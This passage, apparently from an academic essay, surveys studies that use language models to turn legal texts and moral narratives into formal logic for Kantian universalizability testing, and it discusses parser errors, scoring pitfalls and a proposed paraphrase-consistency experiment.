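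Most of this work concerns law. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, point out that an experienced person can encode only four or five pages of law a day and risks burnout. They used language models to translate the complaint-handling rules of an Australian telecommunications code. DeepSeek R1 cut the text into short pieces, and various OpenAI and DeepSeek models turned the pieces into rules with markers for obligation, permission and prohibition. The prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples. The researchers report promising agreement with expert translations.

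The errors they illustrate would matter in ethics too:

- One translation listed the cases in which a company may close a complaint but omitted the general duty not to close it. A program that allows whatever it can't prove forbidden would then let the company close any complaint.
- An early version of the prompt produced an obligation to close a complaint where the law gives only permission.
- Some rules contained facts that appear nowhere in the law.
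- Preconditions often contained too many conditions, too few, or the wrong ones.

An unnecessary condition is sometimes just redundant in a legal rule, but in a maxim it reduces the number of people who act on the maxim in the universalized world. A parser that adds such a condition could therefore tailor Karli's maxim without anybody intending it.

A good average score can also hide a serious error. Horner and colleagues first check whether the translation of a passage is complete, then ask five questions about each rule, stopping at the first failure. A rule that turns a permission into an obligation passes two of the five and scores 0.4. If the passage's only other rule is perfect, the passage scores 0.7, even though a prover would reach the wrong conclusion about what the company must do. They therefore also report a stricter score that counts only perfect passages.

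*PolicyKG* (2026) reports results on a simpler task, classifying rules in an institution's policies as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. Mistral 7B, a small language model, classified 86.9 per cent of 443 rules correctly. It misread 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. *PolicyKG* attributes this to the word "may", which can express either permission or possibility. A basic statistical classifier that counts words and a few markers of obligation reached 90.3 per cent on the same rules. Mistral 7B is far weaker than the best models of 2026, so we can infer little from its errors about what those models could do.

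The right answer is sometimes unclear. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts it as an error to infer "You may eat cake or cookies" from "You may eat cake", and GPT-4o made this error. But the inference is valid in standard deontic logic, because any perfect world in which you eat cake is one in which you eat cake or cookies. In ordinary English, "You may eat cake or cookies" means you may choose either. A parser that translates the English "or" as the logical "or" would therefore change the meaning of the permission, even if it got every symbol right.

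Legal translation is also easier than what Singh needs. The people who drafted the telecommunications code had already decided that complaints and consent matter and wrote those words down, but nobody has decided and written down what matters in the case of the drone.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closer, because it starts from narratives. A language model, Gemma-4 31B, reads a passage of text, finds the moral dilemmas in it and encodes each one for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can be satisfied together. The encoding consists of the situation and two competing duties. In Karli's case, the duties might be:

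```
(declare-const repay Bool)
(assert repay)          ; duty A
(assert (not repay))    ; duty B
```

Z3 would correctly report that the two can't both hold. However, in their prompt, the researchers ask for duties that exclude each other where possible, and recommend pairs of exactly this form. The conflict then comes from the translator, not from any fact about Karli or Jan. For Kant's test, the contradiction has to follow from the maxim and the background facts, so this kind of encoding couldn't replace a maxim. It also can't represent a purpose.

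No published study seems to have used a language model to turn a description of a moral situation into a maxim and then tested that maxim with one of the universalizability encodings, so the accuracy of a complete ethics engine is unknown.

### Which details matter?

Two groups have tested the part of the job that legal drafters do in advance. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) gives language models a short story and asks for up to five morally relevant features, with weights totaling 100 and a reason for each. The models must also recommend an action and list what further information they need. Such a list would be useful in a parser, which should flag that "Karli asks Jan for a loan" leaves out whether Karli means to repay it.

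*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses stories in two versions, one with irrelevant details added. In one story, a nurse wants to hire an agency instead of attending a family ritual at which relatives share out the care of their elders. The longer version adds a ticking clock, creaking chairs and a spoon tapping a glass. A model with good judgement should give the same answer to both versions.

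A ticking clock is easy to ignore, though. Details like "Jan is a friend" or "just this once" tempt people because they seem relevant to the case. The longer story also has Anika's mother sigh softly, apparently as another irrelevant detail, but a sensitive relative might hear the sigh as a sign that Anika has hurt her. Marking it as irrelevant is a small moral judgement, and the models' scores depend on that judgement.

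### Choosing maxims in advance

A designer could avoid parsing each new situation by choosing maxims in advance. The philosopher Oluwaseun Sanwoolu argues for using Kant's test to form and check maxims for AI. The makers of a customer-service program might consider the maxim "When a customer asks for a refund, I will mislead her about the policy in order to save the company money". If every company did this, customers would stop believing what companies told them, so the makers would reject the maxim and try an honest one.

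This is a sensible use of the test, because people can argue about the wording at leisure. It also leaves much less room for tailoring, since nobody knows yet which customer will call. But the program still has to recognize when it is misleading someone. If it tells a caller "We'll look into it" just to end the conversation, every word may be true, and somebody or something has to decide whether that counts as misleading her.

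The Italian philosopher Daniela Tafani goes further and criticizes treating the categorical imperative as an algorithm. Singh cites her *Imperativo categorico come algoritmo* (2021) for the view that human ethics can't apply to AI, which would need theories of its own. If that is right, even a perfect parser wouldn't make a drone a Kantian agent. The objection has less force against a program that only checks a person's plan. When Karli enters her maxim, the will in question is hers, and Isabelle is not a moral agent.

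### Has the parser already made the judgement?

A parser that reads Karli's story and returns "false promise" settles much of the moral question before the prover starts, because it chooses which features of the story are relevant. If Hare was right that this choice is already a moral judgement, the logic needs as input a judgement it was supposed to produce.

Language models make this circularity worse. A model trained on millions of moral opinions can probably produce a verdict on Karli before it writes her maxim. It might choose "false promise" because its training already favors the verdict that the plan is wrong. If Karli needed the money to visit her dying mother, the model might instead write "borrow from a friend with uncertain prospects of repaying". The prover would then confirm whichever verdict the model started with.

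The objection doesn't show that the logic is useless, because recognizing that an act is a lie doesn't settle whether it is permissible, as Kant's example of the murderer at the door shows. Courts also separate what somebody did from what the law says about it. A jury that decides whether a killing was intentional influences the verdict, but a lawyer can still tell whether to appeal against the finding of fact or the ruling on the law.

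A written maxim gives Jan the same opportunity. She can read "ask a friend for a loan", object that it leaves out Karli's intention not to repay, and demand another run. She couldn't do this with Delphi, a program that learned to make moral judgements from a large set of human ones. Singh recalls that an early version told users to commit genocide if it would make everyone happy, and complains that nobody can determine why it did.

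The division also lets a program compare cases. If Karli and Tom do the same thing and the parser writes different maxims for them, the program can flag the difference without determining which maxim is better. This catches favouritism but misses consistent errors, so a parser that describes every fraud as borrowing will pass.

### One event, many accounts

An experiment could measure how much the parser's choice of words matters. A researcher would list the facts of Karli's loan, including that she doesn't intend to repay, and collect a hundred accounts that each contain all those facts. Karli's account might say that she asked a friend to help her out, and Jan's that Karli cheated her. A language model would turn each account into a maxim, and the same prover would judge all the maxims with the same background facts. The researcher would then calculate the share of verdicts that differ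 from the most common one.

That number alone could mislead, so the researcher would need a second set of a hundred accounts in which Karli does intend to repay. Suppose, to invent some results, that two parsers led to these numbers of prohibitions:

| Parser | False promise | Honest loan |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| B | 90 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Parser A is consistent but useless, because it marks everyone who borrows as acting wrongly. Parser B is more useful because it usually distinguishes the two Karlis, although its verdict changes on a tenth of the dishonest accounts.

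Two further comparisons would help. One is to submit the same account several times, because Horner and colleagues found that language models' translations varied even at the settings meant to prevent variation. The other is to ask the language model for a verdict directly, without a maxim or prover. If its direct verdicts were just as stable and distinguished the two loans equally well, the logic would add a record of the reasoning but would not make the verdicts more reliable.

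In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) did something similar without Kant's test. They told three fairly small language models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists, and gave them three differently framed versions of each scenario. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers compared the three answers in pairs. In up to 78 per cent of the pairs, the two answers contradicted each other.

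Nokhiz and colleagues count conflicts in the stated reasons or conditions as well as in the verdicts, so 78 per cent is not the share of verdicts that changed. Conflicts between verdicts alone could not exceed 67 per cent, because at least two of three yes-or-no verdicts must agree, which leaves at most two conflicting pairs out of three. Some contradictions may also have come from the translation into logic, and some from the questions, since the versions reflected slightly different moral tensions and a thoughtful person might have answered them differently.

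The proposed experiment would face that last difficulty too. Before collecting the accounts, somebody has to decide which facts an account must contain to count as describing the same event. If the required facts don't include that Jan is saving for an operation, the accounts can differ on that fact and still count as paraphrases. Two researchers who disagree about whether the operation matters would then disagree about whether a changed verdict is an error.
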